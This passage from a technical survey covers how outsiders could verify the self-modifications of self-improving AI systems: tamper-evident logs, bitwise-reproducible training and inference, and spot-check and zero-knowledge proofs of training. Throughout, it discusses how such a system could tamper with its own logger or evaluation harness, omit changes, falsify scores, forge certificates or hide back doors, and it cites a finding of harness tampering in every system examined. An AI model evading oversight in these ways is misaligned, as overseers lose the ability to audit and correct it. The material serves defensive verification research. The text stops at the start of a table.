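Most agent software produces a log as a by-product. *The Log is the Agent* (Nakajima, 2026) presents ActiveGraph, a system in which the log is the primary record. ActiveGraph computes the agent's current state by replaying an append-only log from the beginning. It records a change to the agent's rules as an event in this log, just as it records a tool call or a finding.

Language models can answer the same question differently each time, so ActiveGraph stores every response under a hash of the request. A replay uses the stored responses instead of calling the model again. In a strict replay, the agent's code runs again, and the software reports the first event that differs from the record. In the demonstration, an agent researches three sample companies, producing 671 events, including 103 model calls. A reader can trace a claim in the final memos back to the call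 that produced it.

Nakajima suggests that a self-improving agent could branch the log just before a proposed change, run the old and new versions from there, and compare them without repeating the earlier model calls. This is close to the controlled comparison that most studies of self-improvement lack, but Nakajima doesn't build or test such an agent. Replaying stored responses also can't confirm that the model produced them. And because the log doesn't record what happens inside the model, replay suits changes to agent code better than changes to weights.

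Bindschaedler and colleagues keep a more conventional agent log but publish its Merkle roots on a public blockchain, where the operator can't change them. This "anchoring" serves the same purpose as witnesses. In their tests, the verifier caught all ten conflicting histories with anchoring and none without it. Recording an event took about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes. They project that publishing one root for every 100 events would cost $2.30 per 100,000 events on a low-fee blockchain and $6,885 on the main Ethereum network. The workload was mostly synthetic, but tool calls and training runs take so much longer than recording that the delay hardly matters.

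### What developers record today

Google (2023) compared a training run to a software build and proposed protecting models the same way, with digital signatures and records of how they were made. Signing has advanced further than record-keeping. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF, 2025) released a standard for signing models, and NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification* confirms that the company uses it to sign every model in its NGC catalog. The publisher hashes each of the model's files and signs the list of hashes. If the publisher uses the signing service Sigstore, the signing event also goes into a public append-only log, according to the documentation for *model-signing 1.1.1*.

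A signature shows who published a model and that nobody has altered it since, but not how the publisher made it. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) describes three levels of maturity, the lowest being basic signing. At the middle level, signatures also link a model to the models and other components it came from, and at the highest they also cover structured information about its development. R5 requires roughly the highest level, repeated for every self-modification.

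Few public models have records nearly this complete. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) examined the metadata of 1.92 million models on the sharing site Hugging Face. Only 7.1% declared their training datasets and 29.6% named the model they were based on, and these entries are labels rather than hashes. In October 2026, the summary of an OpenSSF (2026) conference talk still described AI models as outside established provenance frameworks and listed unsigned models and alterable pipeline histories among the gaps. Companies may keep much better records internally, but outsiders can't check them.

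### Missing entries

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) includes a short proof that signatures and hashes can't detect an action left out of a log. If a system breaks a rule and doesn't log the action, the remaining entries and their hashes are exactly what they would have been without it, so every check still passes. The paper also cites an experiment with 28 planted omissions and fabrications. A hash chain over the log kept by the agent's own software flagged none of them, while a log kept outside that software flagged all 28.

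Self-modifications are somewhat easier to catch than ordinary actions because they leave a changed system behind. If outsiders can hash the running system, they can check that the result matches the last entry. In the example above, deleting entry 2 before publication would leave an unexplained jump from W₁ to W₂. A dishonest operator could still merge entries 1 and 2, omit failed attempts, or make a change and undo it before anyone checked.

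*No Decision Without a Record* (2026) proposes a gate that refuses permission for an action until its record is safely stored. For self-modification, this would mean that only a separate program could replace the live code or weights, and that it would always record the change first. The gate can't stop a change that bypasses it.

Auditors can also compare the log with a list of events it should contain, such as every job in the computing cluster's schedule. *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes* (2026) argues that a log's completeness can be measured only against such a list, and that even a perfect match can't rule out activity that the list doesn't cover.

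*Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (2026) adapts capture-recapture, a method for estimating the size of animal populations. Suppose one log has 90 actions, an independent log has 80, and 72 appear in both. The second log contains 80% of the first log's actions, so its 80 actions imply a total of about 100. Together the logs contain 98 different actions, so about 2 are missing from both. In the paper's tests, the estimated range contained the true number about 95% of the time when the logs shared exact identifiers, but only 19% when the chance of losing a record depended on the action. A system that hid particular changes would create that dependence, so the method is better suited to estimating accidental gaps than deliberate omissions.

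### A system that controls its own logger

Bindschaedler and colleagues accept that once an intruder controls the machine, nobody can trust its new log entries. Older entries remain safe if their hashes have already left the machine. If the machine logs one event per second and publishes a root every 100 events, up to 100 seconds of history is exposed. A self-improving system that can edit its logger has the same control as the intruder, possibly from the first entry. This risk is realistic, since *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (2026) found tampering in the records of every self-improving system it examined.

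The basic safeguard is to run the logger and store its signing keys where the system can't write. *Atlas* (2025), a framework for recording how developers build models, adds trusted hardware that can certify which program it is running. Outsiders can then check that the logger is the published version. A stolen hardware key would defeat this protection, as would any way to bypass the protected machine.

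A separate logger can still receive false information. If the system reports its own test scores, the logger will sign them even if they are false, so the scores have to come directly from a harness that the system doesn't control. Someone other than the system also has to approve updates to the logger, which in effect becomes part of the fixed verifier.

### Storing the checkpoints

At 512 bytes each, a million entries take about half a gigabyte, although full prompts and outputs would add to that.

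In each checkpoint, a trillion weights at two bytes each take 2 terabytes. R1 also requires saving the optimizer's state. The widely used Adam optimizer keeps two running averages per weight, which add 8 terabytes at four bytes each. Saving all of this after each of 1,000 self-modifications would take 10,000 terabytes.

The common reply is to put only hashes in the log. *OVIG* (2026), a protocol for checking training done by someone else, keeps the checkpoints, optimizer states and data elsewhere and publishes their Merkle roots. An auditor can check part of a file without the whole file. If the developer splits a 2-terabyte checkpoint into 2,000 pieces, 11 hashes prove that one piece belongs to the checkpoint.

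The developer still has to store the files. *SciCheck* (2026) reduces the storage needed by recording one root per epoch (a full pass through the training data) and keeping only the segments that a checker later selects. The trainer never needs room for more than one epoch's checkpoints.

But a hash can't restore a deleted checkpoint, and R5 requires all of them. The developer in the example could keep only every fiftieth checkpoint, which takes 200 terabytes, and auditors could recompute the others, but only if outsiders can repeat training exactly. This uses less storage but more computing time.

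### When the law requires deletion

A complete log of self-modifications is likely to contain personal data, because prompts, training examples and test outputs can all contain it. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right, in many cases, to have their personal data erased, but an append-only log is designed to prevent erasure.

Bindschaedler and colleagues propose keeping only hashes and basic metadata in the log and storing the contents separately in encrypted form. To erase something, the operator destroys its key. The hashes remain, so the chain can still be verified. But in their design, one key generates the keys for a whole batch of events. Deleting a single event's key doesn't erase the event, because anyone with the batch key can recreate the deleted key. The operator has to destroy the batch key or re-encrypt what should survive. Bindschaedler and colleagues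 don't claim that this satisfies the GDPR. Whether it does may depend on the country and on whether the remaining metadata can still be linked to a person.

Copies of the information can also survive outside the log. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026), a survey of 435 works on agents with lasting memory, argues that a deletion should also reach whatever the agent derived from the deleted record. The survey finds that research focuses more on accumulating such information than on governing it or giving it up. In a self-improving system, the derived material can include summaries, synthetic training data and the weights of every later version. Removing a person's data from the weights may require retraining, which would be another self-modification to log.

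Erasing data also damages verifiability, because nobody can then replay the changes that used it. An independent laboratory could replay those changes before the deletion and sign the result, but later auditors would have to trust the laboratory.

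## Repeating a training run exactly

To check that the logged code and data produced the logged weights, an outsider has to run the training again and compare hashes. The hashes match only if both runs produce exactly the same weights, down to the last bit.

### Deterministic and bitwise reproducible

A computation is deterministic if it gives the same result each time on the same machine and software. It is bitwise reproducible if it also gives the same bits on different hardware, such as another company's graphics chips (GPUs), which do most of the arithmetic in training. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction, but *Determinism and reproducibility*, a guide from the chipmaker AMD, calls a run "reproducible" if it repeats with the same seed, settings, hardware and software. A promise of "reproducible" training can therefore mean much less than an auditor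 would assume.

Setting the random seed doesn't guarantee either property. All the experiments in *Error Diffusion Replaces Latent Weights* (2026), a paper on training compact language models, used fixed seeds, but the loss (the measure of error that training reduces) still differed by up to about 0.02 between repeats of one configuration. Determinism on one chip also doesn't carry over to another. In *Brain-Aligned Latent Actions* (2026), a robotics paper, training that was stopped and resumed gave bit-for-bit identical results, except when the run moved between two kinds of NVIDIA GPU, the A100 and the A10.

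### Why the bits differ

Computers do most of this arithmetic in floating point, a format that keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds off the rest. Suppose a computer keeps four digits. It rounds 1000 + 0.4 to 1000, and adding another 0.4 gives 1000 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 1000.8 rounds to 1001:

- (1000 + 0.4) + 0.4 = 1000
- 1000 + (0.4 + 0.4) = 1001

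Neither answer comes from a malfunction, but training involves an enormous number of sums, and each step starts from the result of the previous one, so tiny differences can grow. In *CertiSum*, Rhyner, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 8 billion weights for 200 steps, once on AMD chips and once on NVIDIA chips. Both runs used 4-bit numbers, the chipmakers' own software for the main operations, the same starting weights and the same data in the same order. On web text, the two runs' losses differed from the first step onward, with a median difference of 0.75% and a maximum of 13.34%.

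The order of addition depends on the hardware. A GPU splits a long sum among thousands of small processing units and combines the partial sums, while an ordinary processor may add from one end to the other. A cluster also splits sums among its GPUs, so using more GPUs changes the grouping. Some programs choose between several versions of an operation by timing them, so a small change in speed can change the order. Others add partial results as soon as they are ready, so the result can vary between runs on the same machine.

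The company Gensyn had to remove this source of variation and several others to train Open-1B, a language model that anyone should be able to audit. Donaghy and colleagues describe RepOps, the company's library of operations, which adds numbers in one fixed order on every supported chip.

Fused operations cause another difference. Programs often multiply two numbers and add a third. A fused instruction does both and rounds once, while separate instructions round after the multiplication and again after the addition. With four significant digits, 1.234 × 1.111 − 1.370 gives 0.000974 with one rounding and 0.001 with two. Compilers choose between these methods differently on different chips, so RepOps always uses two roundings. Division by a whole number can also differ in the last bit, because an ordinary processor divides directly while NVIDIA's software multiplies by the reciprocal, so Open-1B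 always multiplies by the reciprocal.

Hardware also differs in how it handles numbers very close to zero. Floating-point formats include some that are slow to compute with. Apple GPUs replace these with zero, while ordinary processors and NVIDIA GPUs keep them by default. RepOps replaces them with zero on every machine, because the results have to match and Apple GPUs can't keep them.

The same seed produces different random numbers on an ordinary processor, an NVIDIA GPU and an Apple GPU because each platform has its own formula for turning a seed into a sequence. On an NVIDIA GPU, the numbers also depend on how the software divides the work. RepOps computes the random number at position *i* directly from the seed and *i*, so the number doesn't depend on which chip computes it or when.

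Finally, ordinary data loaders put training examples in a different order when the number of GPUs changes. Donaghy and colleagues define one fixed sequence of text windows, each 4,097 tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word), and assign them to the GPUs in turn. Window 30 goes to GPU 30 in a cluster of 48 and to GPU 6 in a cluster of 8, but it contains the same text and belongs to the same training step. This solution is reaching ordinary tools. PyTorch's *Bringing Elastically Deterministic Data Loading to TorchTitan with Zephon* (2026) presents a loader that keeps batches identical across different numbers of GPUs, as long as the data recipe stays the same.

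### Replaying one step of Open-1B

Open-1B has 1.61 billion weights. Gensyn trained it on 400 billion tokens in 80,957 steps, using six servers with eight NVIDIA H100 GPUs each. The run took 29.5 days, including 1.7 days for failures and other engineering problems. At every step, the software hashed the data, the weights, the optimizer's state and the gradient, which is the calculated direction and size of each weight's change.

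An auditor can replay one step of the cluster's work on a single machine:

1. Load the weights, the optimizer's state and the position in the data from just before the step.
2. Process the text that went to the first GPU, in the same small batches, and add up the gradients.
3. Do the same for the other seven GPUs in that server, one after another, adding each result to a running total.
4. Repeat this for the other five servers, and combine the six totals in the order ((1 + 2) + (3 + 4)) + (5 + 6).
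5. Update the weights, hash the result and compare it with the published hash.

The machine never has to hold 48 gradients at once, but it does have to add them in the same order as the cluster. Donaghy and colleagues found that adding the gradients on one device matched the result from NVIDIA's standard communication software to about one part in 100 billion. That difference is small enough for nearly any purpose, but it would still change the hash.

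Gensyn released the data, the training code, a checkpoint for every 100 steps and a replay program for ordinary processors, Apple chips and consumer NVIDIA GPUs. At the speed measured on one server, a single H100 would take about 15 minutes to replay a typical step and about 2.4 years to replay the whole run. Gensyn therefore wants many auditors to share the work, each checking individual steps. But only one step in a hundred starts from a published checkpoint. To check the last step before the next checkpoint, an auditor has to replay the 99 steps before it, which would take about a day on one H100.

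Gensyn restarted the run six times from earlier checkpoints and validated the restarts with the hashes of the repeated steps. This tests determinism on the same cluster, but not agreement across different hardware. Rhyner and colleagues point out that Donaghy and colleagues report no replay on a different number of devices, though they claim their method works for any number.

RepOps, Gensyn's library, is proprietary, which limits what a replay can establish. A matching hash shows that the published data and recipe produce the published weights when RepOps does the arithmetic. If the library contained a mistake or a back door, both the original run and the replay would use it, and the hashes would still match. To check for this, auditors would need to read the library's source code or, better, write a second library that follows the same rules and produces the same bits. Until then, they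 have to trust Gensyn to have implemented the arithmetic correctly and without a back door.

### The cost, and two cheaper methods

On one server, ordinary PyTorch processed 288,000 tokens per second and Open-1B's software processed 42,100, so PyTorch was 6.8 times as fast. On six servers, PyTorch was only 5.2 times as fast, because the slow network between the servers slowed it more than Open-1B's software. These comparisons leave out hashing, which added about 6 seconds to each step. With hashing included, PyTorch was about 6.7 times as fast on six servers. Donaghy and colleagues expect to remove nearly all of the added time by hashing on the GPUs.

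To reach even this speed, Gensyn had to use 8-bit integers for most of the multiplication. In the usual 16-bit floating-point format, the reproducible software was 12.2 times slower than PyTorch on one server. By the end of training, the loss differed by about 0.2 from that of a 16-bit PyTorch version. Gensyn also could train on only a tenth as much data as OLMo 2 1B, a similar open model. Open-1B averages 25.4 on a set of benchmarks, compared with 31.9 for OLMo 2 1B.

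Determinism alone adds far less overhead. In Rhyner and colleagues' comparison of published systems, deterministic training with the Megatron Core library takes about 2% longer. Most of Open-1B's overhead therefore seems to come from making different kinds of hardware produce the same results, though some may come from software that Gensyn has had less time to optimize.

Rhyner and colleagues avoid the need for a fixed order. If a computer rounds only once, after finishing the sum, every order gives the same answer. In the four-digit example, a computer that kept 1000.8 in full until the end would get 1001 either way. Exact sums are normally too slow, but the 4-bit numbers in their system have so few digits that the chip's ordinary 24-bit sums are usually exact. In a test on web text, 24 bits were enough for 99.2% of matrix multiplication results, whatever the order. The software uses quick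 checks to identify results that are guaranteed to be exact and computes the others with slower, exact arithmetic. A fixed order alone wouldn't make AMD and NVIDIA chips agree, because they round intermediate results differently.

With this method, 200 training steps gave identical weights and optimizer states on AMD and NVIDIA chips. The results also stayed identical when the researchers changed the number of GPUs during a run. Compared with the same system without exact reproducibility, each step took 11.8% to 60.5% longer on larger inputs and up to 77.3% longer on smaller ones. The gap might be wider against a chipmaker's best 4-bit software. On the larger inputs, though, the method was at least as fast as ordinary 16-bit training. The tests used at most four GPUs, so the overhead on a large cluster is still unknown.

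Zhu, Xin and colleagues (2026) use a related method in *Different Parallelism, Same Bits*. Where they can, they split the work so that each GPU computes complete results, which don't need to be added together. Elsewhere they convert partial results to whole numbers before adding them, because whole-number addition gives the same answer in any order. Training steps took 0.98 to 1.04 times as long as with unmodified software, whereas forcing programs to follow an agreed order can reduce training speed by up to 91%. But they aimed to make two programs within one training system produce matching results, which is easier than matching results between AMD and NVIDIA chips.

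### Replaying what a model wrote

A self-improving system's decision to change itself is usually text or code that a model wrote. To check that the model wrote what the log contains, an auditor has to give the same model the same prompt and see whether it writes the same edit.

Models usually choose each token partly at random. Developers can turn this off by making the model always choose the most likely token, but the answers may still vary. In one comparison cited in *CoRun* (2026), hosted models' task scores differed by up to 70% between runs that should have been identical.

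A server's answer to one request can depend on how many other people are using it at that moment. The server handles several requests at once, and its software adds numbers in an order that depends on the size of the batch. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* identifies this as the main reason the same request can get different answers. It argues that the common explanation, that the GPU's many processing units finish in an unpredictable order, is mostly wrong, since a GPU that multiplies the same two matrices 1,000 times gets the same bits every time.

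A single different token can change everything after it. Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-42*, ran 350 requests one at a time and then again on a busy server. Typically, the two outputs matched for hundreds of tokens, but almost nothing matched after the first difference. If the model is rewriting its own training code, one different token could lead to a completely different edit.

Thinking Machines Lab's solution is to add numbers in the same order for every batch size. Hatta notes that this gave identical answers in 1,000 runs of one model, with an overhead of 61.5%. That is probably extra running time, since Rhyner and colleagues report runs taking 1.6 to 2.1 times as long as normal. SGLang, a program for serving models, later reduced the overhead to about 34%.

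Some cases are worse than these averages. Gond and colleagues ran 11 requests together on SGLang at 931 tokens a second. When one of the requests needed a deterministic answer, all 11 had to use the slower method, and the speed fell to 415 tokens a second. *CoRun* found that matrix multiplication with a fixed order could be up to 36.2 times slower.

Gond and colleagues' own system, LLM-42, first generates the answer with the fast method, then rechecks the tokens in groups of a fixed size, which keeps the order of addition the same. If a token differs, the system goes back to the last match and continues from there. More than half of the requests never need this step, and requests that don't need determinism skip the check. *CoRun* instead controls which requests run together and pads the batches to standard sizes. LLM-42's approach seems to suit a self-improving system better, because only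 the outputs that lead to retained changes would need rechecking.

An auditor with different GPUs may still get different outputs. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* that this can happen even with the same model, prompt and software. Changing the number of GPUs can also change the output. Rhyner and colleagues asked a model 32 questions, first one at a time on one GPU and then in batches of four on four GPUs. In PyTorch's deterministic mode, 25 answers stayed the same, and with exact sums all 32 did.

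In reinforcement learning, a model trains on its own answers, which the training software scores, so repeating a run exactly requires reproducing those answers. vLLM's documentation page *Reproducibility* explains how to do this on a small model. Users have to remove one fast attention library, switch on deterministic modes in two programs and set four more options. If a log leaves out any of these settings, it could be impossible to repeat a run that was reported honestly.

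### A system that rewrites its own training kernels

A kernel is a small program that performs one operation on a GPU, such as multiplying two matrices. Suppose a self-improving system starts with reproducible kernels like Open-1B's and can rewrite them. Its evaluation harness rewards speed and checks that each new kernel gives roughly the right answers. One candidate adds numbers in whatever order is fastest on the chip. It passes the check and trains the model five or six times as fast, so the harness keeps it. Outsiders with different hardware then can't replay the training.

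The harness worked as designed. Ordinary kernels are fast partly because they can add numbers in any order, so a search for speed will tend to find kernels that break reproducibility. The speed advantage also builds up, because a system that trains five times as fast can test five times as many changes on the same chips. One irreproducible kernel, even one that saves only 1% of the time, is enough to make the whole run irreproducible, because every later calculation depends on the output of the earlier ones.

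A separate gate could reject such kernels by running each new kernel on several kinds of hardware and requiring the results to match each other. Requiring them to match the old kernel's bits would be too strict, since a new kernel can add in a different fixed order and be just as reproducible. The gate also needs a separate test of whether the answers are correct. Exact sums would simplify the checks, because each sum has only one correctly rounded answer. The system could then rewrite its kernels in any way that kept the bits the same. With or without exact sums, a gate can try only a limited number of inputs, and a kernel might behave differently on others.

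A replay can reproduce a kernel's output, but not its exact running time. If the harness kept a kernel because it was 1% faster, an auditor might measure it as 1% slower. The log therefore has to include the original timings, and the auditor has to repeat the measurements enough times to tell whether the difference is real.

Developers have their own reasons to want repeatable training. In *OpGuard*, a paper partly from ByteDance's AI team, Zhou, Zhao and colleagues look for bugs by comparing two runs bit by bit, because overall measures such as the loss are too noisy to show where a fault began. Zhu and colleagues found a more direct benefit in reinforcement learning, where one program writes the answers and another trains on them, and small numerical differences between the two can ruin the model. In their experiment, ordinary training collapsed, and the model's score on a mathematics competition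 fell from 34.3% to 2.2%. When the two programs' numbers matched exactly, the model kept improving for all 300 steps.

So a self-improving system might keep some of these properties because they help it train better models. But debugging and stable training require agreement only within a developer's own cluster. An outside auditor with different chips needs agreement across both sets of hardware, and neither benefit gives the developer a reason to provide that. The most promising development is that the slowdown is shrinking. If bitwise reproducibility added 12% to training time rather than 500%, selection for speed would disfavor it much less, though a harness that ranked candidates by speed alone would still choose the faster kernel.

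### Tolerances and reference implementations

Developers could accept results that are nearly the same, as Hatta's R2 allows within a declared tolerance. People already judge training runs this way. In *Reproducing Olmo 3 7B Pre-training in MaxText*, Amirkhanyan, Ran and colleagues (2026) retrained an open model on Google's chips and matched the original, which was trained on GPUs, on held-out tests. *Beyond Random Sampling* (2025) compared two small models, one trained on Cerebras hardware and one on an NVIDIA GPU, and their scores on eight benchmarks differed by less than 0.5%. However, both models did no better than guessing on at least three of the benchmarks, which weakens this evidence.

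Similar scores show that two recipes work about equally well, but an auditor also wants to know whether anyone added anything to the training. Donaghy and colleagues warn that a few data points can be enough to plant a back door, which ordinary benchmarks may never trigger. The tolerance for differences between runs also can't be very strict, because honest runs have to pass. In Rhyner and colleagues' comparison of AMD and NVIDIA hardware, the losses of honest runs on source code differed by up to 20% within 200 steps.

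Checking one step at a time from a saved checkpoint allows a much smaller tolerance, because differences have no time to grow. But if each of Open-1B's 80,957 steps could change a weight by an unexplained 0.001% of its size, always in the same direction, the changes could add up to about 81%. An auditor would have to check each step against the limit and also look for changes in the same direction across many steps.

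Tolerances are also risky for testing kernels. Rhyner and colleagues explain that a new kernel usually adds numbers in a different order from the one it replaces, so testers accept small differences in the results, which could let many incorrect kernels through. A self-improving system that tries thousands of kernels is likely to find some of these, even if it isn't trying to cheat.

A reference implementation is a slow, simple version of a program that defines the correct answer. The system could train with fast kernels while auditors used the slow ones. LLM-42 already does something like this for text. Because tokens are discrete, a small rounding difference usually doesn't change which one the model picks, so the fast and slow versions usually agree exactly. In training, even a tiny difference remains in the weights, so auditors would again have to accept results within a tolerance unless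 the fast kernels matched the reference bit for bit.

The developer could also test changes with fast kernels, then repeat only the successful training runs with reproducible kernels. Suppose a fast run takes one day and a reproducible run takes six. Testing 50 changes would take 300 days of computing with reproducible kernels, but only 56 if the developer used fast kernels and repeated just the best run. The repeated run's weights would differ slightly from the fast run's, so the harness would have to test the new weights, and later versions would have to build on them. Outsiders could then reproduce every version the system kept, but not the 49 failures or the winning change's original score, so they would have to trust the log about why the system chose that change.

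## Checking a training run without repeating all of it

Even when training is repeatable, repeating all of it takes an outsider about as much computation as it took the developer. Replaying a few steps chosen at random takes much less. The developer first commits to a record of the state before and after every step, usually by hashing it. The steps to replay are chosen only after that, so the developer can't run just those steps correctly and cheat on the others.

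### The odds of catching a false step

Call a step false if its recorded result doesn't follow from the recorded starting weights, data and update rule. Suppose an auditor replays each step with probability p, and a replay always exposes a false step. One false step escapes with probability 1 − p, so k false steps all escape with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. At p = 1%:

- 1 false step escapes 99% of the time.
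- 100 false steps all escape 37% of the time.
- 500 false steps all escape 0.7% of the time.

One failed replay is enough to reject the whole run. The formula doesn't depend on the run's length, which helps with long runs. Open-1B took 80,957 steps, so an auditor checking 1% of them would replay about 810. If 500 steps were false, or only 0.6% of the run, the auditor would almost certainly catch at least one.

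The fewer false steps a training run contains, the more of it an auditor has to replay to catch one. For a 99% chance of catching at least one, the auditor has to replay about 4.5% of the steps if 100 are false, 37% if 10 are false, and 99% if only one is. Replaying the steps after a false one doesn't reveal it, because they can be computed correctly from the altered weights. A single false step could still matter, since a few data points may be enough to plant a back door.

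### Proof-of-learning and proof-of-training-data

The formula assumes that a replay gives a clear answer, and the first schemes couldn't rely on that. In *Proof-of-Learning*, by Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), the trainer saves checkpoints at intervals and lists the batches used between them. A verifier reruns some of these stretches and accepts the result if the weights are close enough to the saved ones. Jia and colleagues argued that faking such a log would take at least as much computing as training the model. Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, showed that faking one can take far less, and concluded that nobody can make the method provably robust without a better understanding of how training works.

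*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023) addresses how to check which data the trainer used. Its protocol replays a few segments of the run and applies tests that need less compute to every segment, such as looking for odd jumps in the loss. It also uses the fact that a model briefly does better on examples it has just seen. Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, point out that this can show that the trainer used the declared data, but not that the trainer used only those data.

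Experiments with *SciCheck* showed a similar limit. None of the statistical tests could tell fabricated training records from honest ones, and only rerunning parts of the training exposed the fabrications. The models had at most 500,000 weights. Checking a run took 1.5 to 2.3 times as much computation as retraining, mostly because the verifier trained a comparison model.

### How Training Witnesses works

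In Liu and Sharma's scheme, the trainer's own machine does the replay and produces a certificate that outsiders can check with little computation. Their update rule is the compiled program that takes the current weights and optimizer state, plus a batch of data, and returns the next weights and optimizer state.

1. Before training, the software signs a first record. It contains hashes of the update rule and of the starting weights and optimizer state.
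2. Before each update, it records a compact sketch of the weights, a hash of the optimizer's state and a hash of the batch. After the update, it records the new sketch and the new hash.
3. It computes a random number from these records and uses it to decide whether to replay the update. In the tests, it replayed 1% of updates. The number depends on records that are already finished, so the trainer can't know in advance which updates will face a check.
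4. In a replay, it runs the stored rule again on the same inputs. It compares the sketch, the whole optimizer state and one randomly chosen weight.
5. It signs each record with a key that it uses only once, and adds the record to a hash chain.

To make a sketch, the software multiplies each weight matrix by a fixed random matrix with fewer columns and hashes the result. This is fast enough to do at every update. In exact arithmetic, only a change to many weights can leave the sketch the same.

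An outsider then checks the signatures and confirms that each update starts where the last one ended, that the selected updates passed their replays, and that the released model matches a sketch in the record. These checks run on one processor core, and the outsider doesn't repeat any training.

Anyone can also use the certificate to check what was in the training data. The software hashes every window of text of a set length, so a reader can hash a benchmark question and look for a match in the training record. A paraphrase would have a different hash, so finding no match rules out only the exact wording.

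For a model with 2.02 billion weights, training took at most 1.19 times as long as usual and used at most 1.11 times as much memory. Those measurements come from a run on two GPUs with 100 million tokens, while Open-1B was trained on 4,000 times as many. When Liu and Sharma inserted, removed or replaced training data, detection rates closely matched the theory. They spread the altered data evenly over the run, which gives random checks many chances to find it.

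The proven guarantee is weaker than (1 − p)ᵏ, because a replay compares only one weight directly and relies on the sketch for the others. Suppose a false step altered a tenth of the weights and the sketch missed it. A replay would then catch it one time in ten. At a 1% replay rate, each such step would have a 0.1% chance of being caught, and there would be a 61% chance that none of 500 would be caught. This worst case requires the optimizer's state to be correct, but altered data would normally change that state too, and the replay compares all of it.

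The larger assumption is that nobody can forge the signatures on the records, even though the program that signs them runs on a machine the trainer controls. The mathematical proof assumes a cryptographically secure way to show that the program ran correctly, but the fast version relies on obfuscation, which scrambles a program to make it hard to understand or change. Liu and Sharma asked an AI model, Kimi K3, to forge a certificate, and it failed after eight hours. They don't present this test as a full security audit, and it is weak evidence about what a self-improving system could do with months to work on the problem and the signing program on its own machine.

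### Replaying on the auditor's machine

Auditors who replay the training themselves don't have to trust a program on the trainer's machine. *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) applies this to companies that fine-tune models for clients using LoRA, a method that freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. The company commits to a record of each step and saves the complete training state at intervals. Once the company has sealed the records, the auditor chooses steps to check, loads the nearest earlier checkpoint and reruns the training from there. The results have to match the records bit for bit, which removes the tolerance that weakened proof-of-learning.

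In one test on a model with 7 billion weights, the researchers planted a false loss, a false update size and a skipped update in a run of 100 steps. The auditor picked ten steps at random. The first seven passed, and the eighth exposed the false update size. The audit took about 145 seconds, compared with 363 for the training, because the auditor had to load the model and replay the steps leading up to each selected one. Auditing a short run therefore saves less time than the number of selected steps suggests. Short runs also give the auditor a lower chance of catching a fault. An auditor who selects 10 of 200 steps has a 5% chance of selecting a false step if there is only one, 23% if there are five and 41% if there are ten.

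Xia and colleagues tried to improve the odds of catching a false step by focusing on steps with unusual losses or update sizes. This cut auditing time by 49% and 67% in two tests with altered learning rates, but raised it by 38% when the fault was skipped updates, most of which looked normal. They also set the number of checks using the positions of the faults, which a real auditor wouldn't know. Random selection seems the better default against a system that might adapt, because its odds of catching a false step don't depend on what the step looks like.

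Exact replay worked for all 2,100 steps tested on models with 7 to 14 billion weights. The auditor needs matching hardware and software and access to the training states and data. Recording and determinism added 13.4% to 49.9% to the training time of the 7-billion-weight model, and determinism accounted for nearly all of the increase.

*OVIG* is designed for auditors whose GPUs differ from the trainer's. Someone first runs the declared training on several kinds of hardware and measures how far honest gradients differ. After the trainer commits to its results, a committee replays random stretches of the run and rejects any whose gradient differences fall outside the honest range. The check compares the whole spread of differences because an average could hide a large change in a few weights. It caught every attack in the tests and added 14.3% to the computation. With training settings fixed,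 it wrongly rejected fewer than 0.5% of honest stretches.

This tolerance leaves a gap. *OVIG* covers only cheating that shows up in the gradients, and it excludes attacks on the optimizer's state. It also assumes that the calibration and most of the committee are honest, and that the trainer cares about money, because a trainer who fails the audit loses a deposit. If cheating has a 1% chance of being caught, the trainer must stand to lose about 100 times what it would gain for the penalty to deter it. Such a penalty could deter a contractor who wants to save on computing, but it would do little to deter an AI system that wanted to preserve a hidden change and had no use for the deposit.

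### Proving a step without showing it

A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer prove that it carried out a calculation correctly without revealing private inputs, such as the weights or data. The developer turns the calculation into a very large set of equations and produces a short proof that it knows numbers satisfying all of them. It can't fake this proof without breaking the cryptography. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes proofs that fail, except with negligible probability, if the developer uses forbidden data, skips or reorders an update, or changes a setting such as the learning rate.

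Checking such a proof takes seconds at most, but producing one is very slow. According to *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), early practical systems handled only simple models such as logistic regression. A later one, Kaizen, needed about 15 minutes per training step for an image-recognition network. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026), a survey of the field, reports that the VeriLoRA system can prove one LoRA step on models with 3 to 13 billion weights in 122 to 249 seconds, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. At 249 seconds per step, proving a 200-step run would take nearly 14 hours on one GPU.

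Liang and colleagues prove how well the finished model performs instead of how it was trained. The developer commits to the finished weights, the auditor then chooses test texts, and the developer proves how well the committed model scores on them. For a model with 13 billion weights, proving the main operations took 131 seconds, and this time doesn't depend on how long the model was trained. The developer can't tune the model to the auditor's texts because the weights are fixed before the texts are chosen, but the proof doesn't show where the weights came from.

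*Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026) proposed proofs for the largest training runs. Existing provers convert the model to whole-number arithmetic, so they prove a slightly different calculation from the one that GPUs normally run. The proposed proofs would check the GPUs' floating-point arithmetic instead. The trainer would commit to intermediate results during the run and prove only randomly chosen parts of them. Devices on the network would record the traffic between machines, so that the trainer couldn't invent a consistent record of a run that never happened.

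Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues project that this would add about 2% to 10% to training costs and that a first deployable version would take 36 months, but they also list 13 unsolved problems. One is proving that backpropagation, the calculation of the gradients, was done correctly for a model with more than a million weights. They say nobody has done this, which is hard to reconcile with VeriLoRA unless they mean proofs of the exact floating-point arithmetic.

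### The price of catching a single false step

| | What a pass shows | What outsiders have to trust | Largest language model tested | Chance of catching one false step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
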